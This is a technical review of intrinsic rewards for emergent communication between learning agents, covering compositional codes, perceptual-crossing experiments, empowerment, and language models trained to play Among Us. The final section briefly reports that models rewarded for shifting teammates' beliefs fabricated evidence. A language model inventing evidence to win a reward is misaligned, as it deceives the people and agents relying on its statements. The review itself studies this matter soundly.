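Many researchers had proposed limiting the channel to make codes compositional, since a speaker with few symbols has to reuse them. Hazra and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. With four colours, four shapes and messages of two symbols, each chosen from four, there are 16 meanings and 16 possible messages, which allows 16¹⁶ codes. Only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of these are fully compositional. Even among codes that give each meaning its own message, only about one in 18 billion is compositional. However, learning doesn't pick codes at random, so we can't infer from these counts how often agents will find a compositional one. Their stronger argument is that a limited channel can also make agents communicate badly, in two ways.

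### Paying for messages that identify the instruction

A speaker with few symbols may use the same message for different instructions, a failure that Hazra and colleagues call undercoverage. Their remedy is to reward the mutual information between the instruction *K* and the message *M*:

$$I(K;M) = H(K) - H(K\mid M) = H(K) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(k\mid m)\big].$$

The program draws instructions evenly, so *H*(*K*) is a constant and only the last term depends on the speaker. This term is the average log probability of the true instruction, given the message. Nobody knows that probability directly, because it depends on a code that keeps changing. Hazra and colleagues therefore train a separate network, the discriminator, to guess the instruction from the message. If *q* is the probability it gives to the true instruction, then

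$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(k\mid m)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(k\mid m)\big] \ge 0 ,$$

because the left-hand side is an average KL divergence, which is never negative. Replacing *p* with *q* therefore gives a value that can't exceed the true mutual information, and that approaches it as the discriminator improves. At the end of each round the agents receive

$$r + \lambda_1\big(\ln q(k\mid m) + c\big),$$

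where *c* is a constant and λ₁ is a weight. The discriminator learns from stored pairs of instructions and messages. Its errors don't adjust the speaker's network, so it affects the speaker only through this decoding reward.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely combinations of colour and shape, each with its own message. The message removes all the listener's uncertainty, so the mutual information is ln 16 = 2.773 nats. If blue and green instead share a symbol, the message leaves two equally likely possibilities, or ln 2 = 0.693 nats of uncertainty, for the half of the combinations that are blue or green. The average uncertainty is then 0.347 nats, which reduces the mutual information to 2.426 nats. With the weight of 0.1 that Hazra and colleagues give for the single-task version of the grid world, sharing the symbol lowers the agents' reward by an average of 0.035 per round, while completing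 the task earns 1.

This formula does not favour compositional codes over other clear ones. Codes A and B both carry ln 4 = 1.39 nats, so a perfect discriminator would reward them equally. If the reward does favour compositional codes, it is probably because the discriminator has to learn the code too. With code A, what it learns about symbol 1 from red circles also applies to red squares, so it will probably guess correctly sooner and the speaker will receive more reward during training. This fits a finding, which Bailey and colleagues report from several experiments, that new listeners learn compositional languages faster than other languages.

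### Paying for an effect on the listener

The listener may also give up on messages that are too ambiguous, which Hazra and colleagues call speaker abandoning. Their second reward is the mutual information between the message and the listener's next action *a*, given the listener's view of the grid *z*. The derivation is the same as for the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. The speaker can't see the grid, so the probability of a message, *p*(*m*), doesn't depend on *z*. With π for the listener's policy, the result is

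$$I(A;M\mid z) = \sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a\mid m,z)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid m,z)}{\sum_{\tilde m}\pi(a\mid \tilde m,z)\,p(\tilde m)} .$$

The inner sum is the original influence reward for one message, with $\tilde m$ ranging over the alternative messages. The original reward also averages over alternatives, although Hazra and colleagues say that this distinguishes theirs.

The program estimates the average from 20 sampled messages, and the 2023 version samples messages close to the real one more often. If the speaker has sent the symbols for "red" and "circle", the program will compare the listener's response with its response to "red" and "square" more often than with its response to "blue" and "square". A listener that reacts only to the first symbol will then earn little reward. This encourages the listener to attend to each part of a message, which is closer to compositionality than anything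 in the decoding reward.

The influence term is very small, however. In the walking task the listener has four possible moves, so the mutual information between its move and the message can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Hazra and colleagues multiply this by 0.001, so even in a ten-step round it can add only about 0.014. The decoding reward can differ by about 0.28 per round between a perfect code for 16 combinations and messages that carry no information. If either reward improved the language, the decoding reward probably accounted for most of the improvement.

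### Results on unseen combinations

In the 2021 experiments, pairs with both rewards reached a topographic similarity of about 0.9, and in the walking task they earned as much as pairs whose speaker passed on the instruction unchanged. A pair using code B would also earn as much, so this match isn't evidence that the language was highly compositional, although Hazra and colleagues take it as such. In the 2023 revision, they acknowledge that rewards on familiar combinations don't measure compositionality.

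A topographic similarity of 0.9 is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the messages were clear. If the code in which blue and green share a symbol is otherwise compositional, its topographic similarity is 0.80, even though its messages never distinguish blue from green.

Hazra and colleagues also trained agents with the two intrinsic rewards and no task reward. Topographic similarity still reached about 0.6, so fairly orderly codes can develop without any reward for using them well. In the 2023 version, agents with only the task reward scored almost the same, 0.59, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

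The most useful results come from zero-shot tests, which use combinations that never occurred in training. In 2021 the researchers removed every round in which the target was a red square, then asked the trained agents to walk to, push and pull one in three tests. In a fourth test, agents that had learned to push once, push twice and pull once had to pull a heavy object twice. The speaker had to produce a new combination of symbols, and the listener had to apply what it had learned about heavy objects to a different action.

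The 2023 tests withheld four combinations (red squares, yellow circles, green cylinders and blue diamonds) instead of one. The table gives the success rates in both versions. The last column shows the results with a speaker that passed on the instruction unchanged.

| Test | 2021, task reward only | 2021, both added rewards | 2023, task reward only | 2023, both added rewards | 2023, instruction passed on |
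|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk to the object | 73.4% | 80.2% | 52.7% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| push it | 67.2% | 72.5% | 43.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% |
| pull it | 66.8% | 73.3% | 45.4% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| pull it twice | 65.3% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 53.1% | 61.5% |

Pairs with the added rewards did better in all eight comparisons. The gains were 4.5 to 6.8 percentage points in the 2021 version and 15.8 to 20.6 points in the 2023 version. The later gains may be larger because the added rewards matter more when agents have seen fewer combinations, but other changes between the versions may also have contributed.

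The last column shows how much a better language could help. When the speaker passes on the instruction, its messages are fully compositional and never ambiguous, but its listeners still failed in 15% to 39% of rounds. Those failures must come from the listener's difficulty in acting on an unfamiliar message. In the 2023 tests, the intrinsic rewards closed about half of the gap between the ordinary speaker and this ideal one in the walking test, and 69% to 76% of the gap in the others.

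### Other games and other measures

The 2023 version added two games in which the listener picks the target from five objects instead of moving. In one, the agents see images of simple solids such as cubes and cones. In the other, they receive lists of attributes that people have assigned to everyday things, such as "has wheels" for a train.

The researchers also measured two kinds of disentanglement. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message carries one attribute, for instance colour first and shape second. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement is high if each symbol keeps its meaning wherever it appears. Each table cell gives the score with the task reward only, followed by the score with both added rewards.

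| Game | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid world | 0.59, 0.71 | 0.19, 0.40 | 0.21, 0.34 |
| images of solids | 0.36, 0.45 | 0.21, 0.22 | 0.24, 0.17 |
| lists of attributes | 0.32, 0.59 | 0.32, 0.80 | 0.29, 0.11 |

Hazra and colleagues summarise the improvement as roughly 1.5 to 2 times. For topographic similarity, this holds only in the game with lists of attributes, where the score rose by a factor of 1.8. In the other two games it rose by a factor of about 1.2. The drop in bag-of-symbols disentanglement, shown in the last column, is less worrying than it looks, because this measure penalises a code for using the same symbol in different places with different meanings. Such a code can still be unambiguous, just as "orange orange" can mean an orange-coloured orange. Positional disentanglement does not penalise this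 reuse.

Even the best-scoring languages in the grid world have many exceptions. A topographic similarity of 0.71 is lower than that of the code that never distinguishes blue from green, and Hazra and colleagues accept that their rewards don't lead to fully compositional languages.

### What the experiments leave uncertain

The reward and similarity curves in the 2021 paper are averages over five training runs, but the paper gives no measure of how much the zero-shot results varied between runs. Gains of 5 or 6 points could therefore be partly luck, although the improvement on all four tests is some evidence that the rewards help.

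Hazra and colleagues did not test the two rewards separately. They report that speakers trained with both rewards had about twice as much influence on their listeners as other speakers. But they measured influence with the same formula they used as a reward, so the result shows that training worked as intended, not that influence improved the language. Training agents with only the decoding reward would show whether the influence reward is needed.

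The agents also aren't independent learners. As in differentiable inter-agent learning, the listener's errors pass back through the channel during training and adjust the speaker's network. Bailey and colleagues raise the familiar objection that such a pair resembles one large network. This detailed feedback probably helps explain why pairs with only the task reward did so much better than pairs with constant symbols. The experiments show that intrinsic rewards can improve a code when agents already have a good way to find one, but not that the same rewards would help separate learners escape babbling.

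Bailey and colleagues also object that both rewards use information a speaker might not have in a realistic setting, namely the true attributes of the target and how far the listener is acting on the messages. They are clearly right about the listener's behaviour, since the program has to read the listener's action probabilities. The attributes are less of a problem in the grid world, because the speaker's instruction already contains them. With photographs they would be a serious problem, since someone would have to label each one before the discriminator could learn.

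Hazra and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between a language's topographic similarity and its success on unseen combinations of colour and shape. None of their highly compositional languages generalised badly. This supports the idea that compositionality helped, but the speaker's consistency could account for some of the correlation, because an inconsistent speaker confuses its listener and also lowers topographic similarity. When the researchers plotted 200 messages for one unseen combination, the speaker with only the task reward used a variety of messages, while the speaker with the added rewards was consistent.

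### How much this has to do with curiosity

The decoding reward works in the opposite direction from the usual curiosity reward. The discriminator's surprisal, −ln *q*(*k* | *m*), is high when it assigns a low probability to the actual instruction *k* given the message *m*. A surprise bonus would add this amount to an agent's reward, whereas the decoding reward subtracts it from the reward of Hazra's speaker. When blue and green share a symbol, for example, a message about either colour has a surprisal of 0.69 nats. The decoding reward also persists after the agents have learned the code. It is highest when the discriminator has nothing left to learn, at which point a reward for learning progress would have fallen to zero.

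Of the motives that researchers have attributed to children, the decoding reward is closest to the wish to give someone information they need. The speaker gets more reward when a discriminator can infer the speaker's information from its message. But the discriminator only stands in for the listener, so the speaker would get the same reward even if the actual listener could not interpret the message at all.

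Learning progress does appear in the 2021 method, but only for choosing which task to practise. For each task *i*, the program compares the listener's latest reward $r_i$ with a running average $\mu_i$ and chooses tasks with probability

$$p(i) = \frac{|r_i-\mu_i|}{\sum_j |r_j-\mu_j|} .$$

If the reward for pushing has moved 0.1 away from its average and the reward for pulling has moved 0.3, the agents practise pulling in three rounds out of four. The robot dog chose its activities in a similar way, but here the training program chooses. The speaker gets no reward for progress, and progress has no direct effect on what it says. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether curiosity like a child's would make a language compositional.

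### Whether agents need a compositional language to generalise

In the 2021 paper, Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that agents can generalise without compositionality, and claim only that more compositional languages tend to do better on unseen combinations. This reflects a 2020 result by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues. According to Bailey and colleagues, Chaabouni's agents could sometimes communicate about new combinations even though their languages scored low on topographic similarity and both measures of disentanglement.

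A small example shows how this could happen. Four colours and four shapes are each numbered from 0 to 3. The second symbol in a message is the shape's number, and the first is the sum of the colour's and the shape's numbers, starting again from 0 after 3. Colour 2 with shape 3 then gives the message "1 3". The first symbol alone reveals neither the colour nor the shape, and the topographic similarity of the whole code is only 0.17. Yet all 16 messages are different, and a listener that has learned to subtract can decode combinations it has never met. The code in which blue and green share a symbol has a topographic similarity of 0.80, but a listener can't decode every combination from it.

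Whether neural networks would learn such a rule from examples is a separate question. Bailey and colleagues cite a study by Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) of languages in which symbols have no separate meanings. Agents learned these languages as fast as compositional ones and generalised just as well. In experiments by Kottur and colleagues, pairs of agents discussed 64 objects, each with one of four shapes, four styles and four colours. But when the answering agent had a separate symbol for every object, the pair usually failed on new combinations. Even with only 12 symbols, the answering agent used its memory of the conversation to give the same symbol different meanings at different times, and again partly memorised the training examples. Most pairs developed one symbol per attribute value and generalised only when the researchers also erased the answering agent's memory after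 each exchange.

The two sets of results are compatible. A language has to follow some rule that extends to new cases, and giving each attribute its own symbol is the simplest rule but not the only one. Bailey and colleagues suggest two explanations for Chaabouni's finding: either the measures missed a form of compositionality that the agents were using, or the task didn't require any. Topographic similarity, one of these measures, can miss compositionality because it goes down if a language has synonyms, words with several meanings or free word order, all of which are common in human languages. It also measures only the speaker's code, whereas success on new combinations depends on the listener too.

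In other experiments, topographic similarity has predicted generalisation with mixed success. Bailey and colleagues report one study with a strong correlation, two studies of natural images with a poor one, and another where the correlation was sometimes negative. In a further study, generalisation required compositionality in some settings, but compositionality wasn't sufficient. Hazra's correlation of 0.75 is towards the high end of this range, and it comes from a simple world with clearly separated attributes, where the measure should work best.

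Success on withheld combinations is therefore the more convincing result in Hazra's experiments, because it directly shows what the agents can do with their language. Bailey and colleagues recommend reporting both this measure and topographic similarity. They also develop versions of topographic similarity that allow for synonyms and flexible word order.

Their survey also places the two rewards among other methods. By 2026, the evidence clearly favoured giving agents fewer symbols than meanings and keeping listeners from adapting too closely to one speaker, for example by periodically replacing them with untrained ones. In one replacement experiment, languages became most compositional when the researchers replaced all the listeners at once. When listeners are replaced, the speaker does better with a code that a learner can pick up quickly, and the discriminator may create a similar pressure.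 Hazra and colleagues did not compare their rewards with replacing listeners.

A more direct alternative is to train on the measure itself. Vithanage and colleagues (2023), whom the survey also describes, added one loss based on an approximation of topographic similarity and another based on the mutual information between symbols and attributes. Their agents needed less training and reached high accuracy on new combinations more consistently, especially when they had few symbols or little training data. But Bailey and colleagues caution that nearly all such results come from small networks, most with fewer than six million parameters. They add that methods that help in simple worlds may not help in more realistic ones, and may even do harm.

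## Agents that have no task except each other

Most of the agents described so far had a task, such as picking apples or finding treasure, and the intrinsic reward was meant to help them do it. Infants, however, seem to want company before they have anything to talk about. Fernando and colleagues asked which reward would make artificial agents seek each other out in the same way. They gave two agents no task and measured how often the pair made contact. Rewards that depended on a partner's response brought the agents together, but a curiosity reward did not. However, two agents can collect such response-based rewards indefinitely without telling each other anything.

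### Meeting on a circle

The set-up comes from a psychology experiment called perceptual crossing, which Auvray, Lenay and Stewart published in 2009. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (Lerique, 2022) describes two people who each use a mouse to move an avatar along an invisible line and feel a buzz when it touches something. Each avatar can touch three things, which all feel the same: the other person's avatar, a fixed object, and a shadow that copies the other avatar's movements at a fixed distance. When the avatars touch each other, both people feel a buzz, but when one avatar touches the other's shadow, only the person moving the first avatar does. Lerique compares the first case to two people looking each other in the eye, and the second to looking at someone who is looking away.

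People who had to click when they met their partner mostly clicked on the right target. Yet a buzz from the shadow was about as likely to make them click as a buzz from the partner. They succeeded because they met the partner more often than the shadow. Someone who feels a buzz tends to turn back, so when two avatars touch, both people turn back and meet again. When someone touches a shadow, its owner feels nothing and moves on. Two people can therefore end up mostly meeting each other even if neither can tell the partner from a copy.

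In the simulated version, the line is a circle with a circumference of 1. At each of 100 steps, an agent moves 0.05 left or right or stays still. Its shadow is 0.2 away, or four moves. The agent observes its position, its last action, its last reward and whether it was touching something at the previous step. Earlier simulations had selected agents for staying close to each other, but Fernando and colleagues object that this requires an outside judge who knows which contacts are with the other agent. They wanted rewards that an agent could calculate from its own actions and observations. They trained five pairs of agents with each reward.

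### Why curiosity was not enough

For the curiosity reward, each agent has a second network that predicts whether it will be touching something at the next step. If *p* is the network's confidence, the agent receives

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the prediction is right,}\\ p^{\,n} & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The reward for a correct prediction is highest when the network was unsure, and the reward for a mistake is highest when it was sure. With *n* = 4, for example, the reward for a mistake is 0.66 at 90% confidence and 0.13 at 60%. Fernando and colleagues compare this to a scientist who looks for a situation where a theory makes a strong prediction and then tries to prove it wrong.

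Agents with this reward did not develop a lasting preference for each other. They briefly favoured contact early in training, but afterwards they also spent time with the shadows and fixed objects, typically crossing an object, moving away and coming back. The researchers' explanation is that every predictor has limits, so an agent without a partner can always find something that surprises it, even at a fixed object.

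This formula also rewards noise. If the network is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, then with *n* = 4 the agent receives an average reward of 0.29 per step for as long as the event stays uncertain. The average falls to 0.16 when both figures are 90%, and to zero at certainty. An agent could therefore do well by staying near anything moderately unpredictable.

A different curiosity reward might have worked better. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) put a learner in the middle of a room where it could only turn to look at things. Some of the spheres around it stood still, moved back and forth or moved at random. Others behaved in a lifelike way, such as by chasing each other or playing peekaboo with the learner. A learner rewarded for learning progress looked much more at the lifelike spheres. In a room with three random movers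 and one lifelike display, it fixated on the random movers in none of eight tests, while a learner rewarded for prediction error did so in all eight.

This result fits the experiment in which the robot dog turned from its toys to another robot, but in both cases the other agents followed fixed programs. The learner in the room lost interest in the spheres once it could predict them. Kim and colleagues did not test a room in which every agent was curious, so it is unclear whether learning progress would keep two learners interested in each other.

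### Rewards that need a partner

Fernando and colleagues then tried three versions of what they call a drive to be understood. The imitation reward compares the first half of an agent's last ten steps with the second half. The agent earns a reward if it made contact start and stop by moving and then felt the same pattern while standing still, because its partner may have copied it. It also earns a reward if it felt a pattern while still and then reproduced it by moving. Earlier researchers had rewarded agents for keeping their movements similar, which two agents with no task could do perfectly by never moving. The imitation reward prevents this by counting only changes in contact.

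The next version rewards any dependable response, not just copying. Its reward adds two amounts of mutual information. The first, influence, is between what the agent does while moving and what it then feels while standing still. The second, impressionability, is between what the agent feels while still and what it then does. Suppose the partner ends a contact whenever the agent starts one, and starts a contact whenever the agent ends one, with both cases equally common. The imitation reward would be zero, because the partner does the opposite, but the mutual information is 1 bit. The program calculates both amounts over the last 20 four-step sequences and subtracts the amounts for the first 15. The agents therefore get the most reward when the link between them has recently become stronger, much as learning progress rewards a recent fall in error.

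The last version keeps this formula but delays every action by two steps, so that an agent has to anticipate its partner in order to respond in time.

In all three versions, the agents touched each other more than they touched the shadows or fixed objects. The imitating pairs settled into repetitive routines of touching and parting. Pairs rewarded for influence and impressionability were less repetitive. In one typical run, they touched less often late in training but earned more reward, because the reward depends on how systematic the contacts are. With the delay, the agents moved around the circle together, and one would sometimes stop and then catch up.

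Fernando and colleagues explain that an agent can earn these rewards only with a partner that has the matching reward, since objects typically can't imitate or respond. The explanation is convincing, but it means that part of the result follows automatically from the reward formulas. Contact with a fixed object never changes while the agent stands still, so the formulas can't give any reward for it. Although no outside judge identifies the partner, the designers excluded everything that can't move when they chose these formulas.

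The comparison with the shadow is more informative because the shadow moves. Agents earned little reward from it because, as in the human experiment, its owner doesn't feel the contact and has no reason to respond. The researchers acknowledge other limits. They chose by hand which events count, and they assumed that an agent can already tell its own effects from its partner's. Each agent also learned habits that suited one partner, and the researchers don't expect these habits to work with a stranger.

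### When only one agent has something to gain

Impressionability at first seemed unnecessary, because the two agents touched each other just as often when both were rewarded only for influence. They took turns influencing each other, and an agent close enough to influence its partner was also close enough for the partner to influence it.

The researchers then gave one agent a reward that depended on where the other went. At the start of each episode, agent 0 saw either +1 or −1. If it saw +1, it gained a point for every step agent 1 spent in the top half of the circle and lost a point for every step in the bottom half. If it saw −1, the rewards were reversed. Agent 1 did not see the number and earned nothing for being in either half. In this respect the task is harder than Lewis's signalling game, where both players benefit from success.

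Agent 1 did not cooperate without an intrinsic reward, but it went to the correct half when given the full influence and impressionability reward. Agent 0 had learned to use interaction as an incentive, since agent 1 earned its intrinsic reward only when agent 0 engaged with it. This is an advantage over the influence reward in the apple games, where every agent also had food to gain.

When the researchers removed impressionability for both agents, performance fell and the agents spent little time together. They argue that this happened because the task needs one agent to lead and the other to follow, and an agent with only the influence reward has no incentive to follow. Impressionability therefore serves a similar purpose to the listening loss of Eccles and colleagues, because it makes responding worthwhile before the response brings any task reward. However, removing it also reduced the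 total intrinsic reward, so agent 1 may have had less to gain from staying near its partner. Increasing the influence reward to make up the difference would have separated the two explanations.

It is also unclear whether agent 0 was sending a message. Its private number did affect where agent 1 went, so information passed between them. But agent 1 could have reached the correct half just by following its partner, without treating any movement as a sign for "top" or "bottom".

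### How random symbols earn the maximum reward

None of these rewards depends on what an exchange is about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this objection to empowerment, which rewards an agent for control over what it later observes. Suppose two agents take turns sending one of eight symbols over a clean channel, and the receiver always echoes the symbol back. Let *M* be the symbol and *R* the reply. Given the symbol, the reply is certain, so *H*(*R* | *M*) = 0. A sender that picks symbols at random, with equal probability, also receives each reply equally often, so

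$$I(M;R) = H(R) - H(R \mid M) = \log_2 8 - 0 = 3 \text{ bits}.$$

Eight symbols can't carry more than 3 bits, so random chatter already earns the maximum, and a sender can't increase its reward by saying something meaningful. It may even earn less:

| How the sender chooses symbols | How the partner replies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| at random | repeats the symbol | 3 bits |
| at random | sends the next symbol in the list | 3 bits |
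| reports which of eight equally likely events occurred | repeats the symbol | 3 bits |
| reports which of eight events occurred, one of them half the time | repeats the symbol | 2.40 bits |
| at random | ignores the symbol | 0 bits |

In the fourth row, the other seven events share the remaining probability equally. The sender reports events truthfully, but it uses one symbol half the time, so its symbols have less entropy than random ones. The table shows the mutual information under the sender's current policy, whereas its empowerment is 3 bits in each of the first four rows. Training on the current mutual information pushes the sender towards random symbols, while empowerment rewards every way of choosing symbols equally.

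The sender can earn a reward for empowerment without a partner. Belikov describes a robot that can write in a notebook and earns the most by filling it with random symbols. With eight symbols and ten entries, it earns 30 bits, as much as from ten turns with an echoing partner. Empowerment alone therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer a partner to a notebook, but impressionability does, because a notebook does nothing the agent could respond to.

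In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a more general version of the objection. They consider a person with one of several possible goals and measure how much an observer could learn about the goal from what happens. This measure stays the same if the controls are rewired so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome, even though the person then never succeeds. The listener that always opens the next box along is an example. They also prove that empowerment can be very high when the person controls only things unrelated to the goals. Of the measures they compare, only one based on reaching goals can guarantee that the person has useful control.

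Empty exchange isn't necessarily a failure for Fernando and colleagues, because the early contact between infant and caregiver that they wanted to reproduce has no topic either. But they also hope that a drive of this kind could explain how people invent new forms of language. The objection matters for that goal, because their agents can earn the full reward with a dance that refers to nothing.

### Ways to discourage empty exchange

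Belikov thinks agents probably can't solve the problem on their own, because any reward based on information can leave an agent stuck on some toy. Computer games can trap people in the same way, but people eventually have to eat. Belikov therefore proposes giving agents a limited supply of energy. Every action uses some, and as the supply runs down, the agent's movements become weaker and noisier. In one suggested formula, the noise is zero at full energy and grows as the logarithm of the energy falls. An agent low on energy has less control over what happens next, so even one rewarded only for empowerment should look for food.

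Limiting agents' energy would interrupt their chatter but wouldn't make it meaningful. An agent could eat, chat until it was tired and then eat again. If sending a symbol used no energy and tiredness affected only movement, the agent might not even need to stop chatting. Belikov also notes the risk that agents will save energy by refusing to reply. Scarcity seems most likely to help when messages make food easier to get, for instance when a predator can't catch its prey alone, because the agents then have something in their environment to communicate about.

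Other intrinsic rewards could be combined with empowerment. A reward for learning progress would stop once the sender had learned to predict the echo, although two agents could keep earning it by repeatedly changing their code. A reward for information gain would favour messages that reveal something about the other agent's internal state. This is closer to informing someone, but the revealed state could be random. Belikov calculates that watching a fair die yields ln 6 nats, or 2.58 bits, on every throw, so an agent could keep earning this reward indefinitely from a partner that reported private dice rolls.

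It also matters whose control the reward measures. Transfer empowerment, the measure of possible influence that van der Heiden and colleagues used, doesn't remove the problem, because a sender completely controls the decisions of a partner that echoes it. Joint empowerment, which treats the group as a single agent, looks more promising. If it counted only the group's effects on the outside world, agents would be rewarded for messages to each other only when those messages helped the group act. But Belikov points out that agents maximising their own empowerment won't automatically maximise the group's.

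These ideas are still untested. Belikov proposes an experiment with predators and prey that would compare groups with no communication, local messages, a low-capacity broadcast to everyone, and both kinds of message. One measure would be how much time the agents waste on toys.

### Empowerment without a message channel

Agents that seek control can also affect one another without sending messages. *Empowerment* (2013) describes earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy and colleagues, who found that in some situations one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's, while in others selfish agents all end up with a lot of it.

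*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives an example of both. Two pendulums hang from separate hinges, and an elastic tendon joins their tips. Each agent can twist only its own hinge and tries to maximise control over its own angle, treating the other agent's actions as interference. A program uses the known physics to calculate which action will increase an agent's empowerment, so the agents don't learn by trial and error.

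When one agent was much stronger, it swung its pendulum upright and held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, although each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The researchers then made one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other agent could then get upright even where it had previously been too weak.

The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up heading the same way, and each lost most of its control over its own direction. When each agent tried to keep that control, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a variant with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The followers lined up with each other, and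 the leader moved the opposite way.

These groups were highly organised, but none of their agents was trying to communicate. A selfish agent treats its neighbours as noise that reduces its control, so it has no particular reason to seek them out. The tendon and the tendency to align kept the agents interacting, whereas the agents on the circle were free to move apart. The helpful agents come closer to wanting to give someone what they need, but the designers chose whom they would help, and the program calculated how.

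### From contact to reference

A message refers to something when it is about a thing other than the two agents, such as which box holds a prize. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can't test whether messages refer to anything, because the circle contains no object that both agents can touch.

*Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) added a shared object to the human experiment. Twelve pairs of adults explored a line with three fixed objects. Both partners could feel one of the objects, and each could feel another that their partner could not. They had 75 seconds to work out together which object they shared. In the hardest condition, the partner and the objects all felt the same, but people still clicked on the shared object more often than anywhere else. They also spent more time there and met their partner there more often.

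Their mistakes show how much they relied on each other. In about 9% of cases in the hardest condition, someone clicked on their partner's private object, which they couldn't feel themselves. They had apparently concluded from the partner's presence that something was there.

This is a step from contact towards joint attention, but the participants were adults who already had language and were following instructions to cooperate. Deschamps and colleagues also point out that their experiment does not cover two important abilities: deliberately directing someone's attention to an object, as in pointing, and sharing attention to something absent, which people usually do with language.

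The agents on the circle are further from reference than these adults. A simple way to look for reference would be to keep agent 0 away from the correct half after it had signalled. If agent 1 still went there, it couldn't merely be following its partner. Fernando and colleagues plan to study rewards that connect a performance or mark, what it refers to, and how the other agent responds. Their follow-up, *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), instead makes the philosophical argument that people created mime, language and art because they wanted others to understand their inner states.

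## Language models rewarded for changing teammates' beliefs in a deduction game

Language models can already describe events and accuse one another before any training in a game. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used them to play a version of Among Us, a video game in which a group has to work out which of its members is a killer. They rewarded each message by how much it increased the belief of the speaker's teammates that the true culprit was guilty. Teams trained with this reward, and with a loss that trained them to identify the culprit, won twice as often as teams trained only on the game's own rewards, but they also made up evidence.

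### The game

In the standard set-up, five players move around a two-by-two grid of rooms. Four are crewmates, who have to complete tasks in different rooms, and one is the impostor, who tries to kill them. Only the impostor knows everyone's role. Players see everyone in the same room, but a crewmate working on a task sees nothing until the task is finished.

A player who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion. The surviving players each speak twice, in a random order, using at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message. They then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The crewmates win by voting out the impostor or finishing all the tasks. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

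The players are copies of RWKV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The game describes each situation in text, for example by stating that Player Green is leaving the room, and the model picks from a list of permitted actions. During discussions, the model can write anything.

### Why winning teaches little about talking

A crewmate gets 1 point for winning and loses 1 for losing, with some extra reward for completing tasks. After the first murder, four players are left and a single discussion contains eight messages, but the final result gives almost no indication of which messages helped. A crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or vote for an innocent player and win, because the result also depends on how the others vote. Sarkar and colleagues found that even crewmates that could already identify impostors quickly lost this ability when they trained on the game's rewards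 alone, and ended up voting for every player with equal probability.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had similar trouble with Werewolf, another game about finding hidden killers. One side always wins, so the winning side's poor messages earned credit too. The models mixed languages and repeated the game's instructions. To keep training stable, the researchers first had the models imitate expert human players, then used a second language model to withhold credit from bad messages, and stopped training early when problems appeared.

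An exception supports this explanation. In the related game Avalon, the Assassin can win at the end by guessing which opponent is Merlin. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play four Avalon roles, using only wins and losses as the reward, and only the Assassin clearly improved. The Assassin's result often depends on its one guess, so a win or loss gives useful feedback on that guess. The Assassin also learned to say very little before guessing.

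### Polling the crewmates after every message

To get more feedback, Sarkar and colleagues polled every surviving crewmate on whom it would vote for, before the discussion and between messages. They recorded the probability that each crewmate gave to each player. The answers were private and didn't affect the game.

These polls provide two training signals. The first is a listening loss,

$$L = -\ln \pi(q \mid \tau),$$

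where *q* is a vote for the true impostor and τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. If a crewmate gives the impostor a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20, and at 0.6 it falls to 0.51. The positive listening loss of Eccles and colleagues encourages any reaction to a message, while this one encourages only reactions that bring the crewmate closer to the truth.

The second signal is a reward for speaking. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the surviving crewmates' beliefs in the true impostor at one poll, and $B_{t'}$ the sum at the poll before. The crewmate that spoke in between receives

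$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'} .$$

Suppose Green is the impostor, and Pink, Yellow and Blue are the surviving crewmates. Pink saw Green leave the room where the body was. The table gives each crewmate's belief that Green is guilty.

| Moment | Pink | Yellow | Blue | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the discussion | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.50 | |
| after Pink reports what it saw | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.90 | +0.40 |
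| after Green accuses Yellow | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.70 | −0.20 |
| after Yellow backs Pink | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 2.00 | +0.30 |

Pink earns 0.40 and Yellow earns 0.30. When the researchers train impostors, they reverse the sign, so Green would earn 0.20 for misleading Blue. The sum includes the speaker's own belief, so 0.05 of Yellow's reward comes from becoming more convinced by its own message.

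The changes add up to 0.50, which is the difference between the last sum and the first. Once all three crewmates are certain, further messages earn no reward unless the impostor has created new doubts. This is an advantage over the influence reward, which a speaker can keep collecting by sending random symbols to a listener that obeys them.

### Whether these signals are intrinsic

The speaking reward is partly intrinsic, because it adds up the crewmates' own beliefs. But the training program needs the impostor's identity to decide which beliefs to count, and it needs the same information for the listening loss. The crewmates don't have that information, so they can't calculate either signal during a game, whereas a robot dog can calculate its learning progress from its own errors. The two signals are better described as training aids supplied from outside, and the crewmates play without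 them once trained.

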